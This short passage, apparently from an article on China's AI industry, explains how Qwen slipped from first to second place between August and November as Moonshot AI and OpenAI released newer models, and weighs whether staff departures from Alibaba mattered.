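Qwen's rank depended on its competitors' work as much as on its own. Moonshot AI went from Kimi K3 in the summer to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. Between August and November, Qwen fell from first to second in China. It might have stayed ahead of Moonshot if Lin, Yu and Hui had still been at Alibaba, but it could also have fallen behind without losing anyone.
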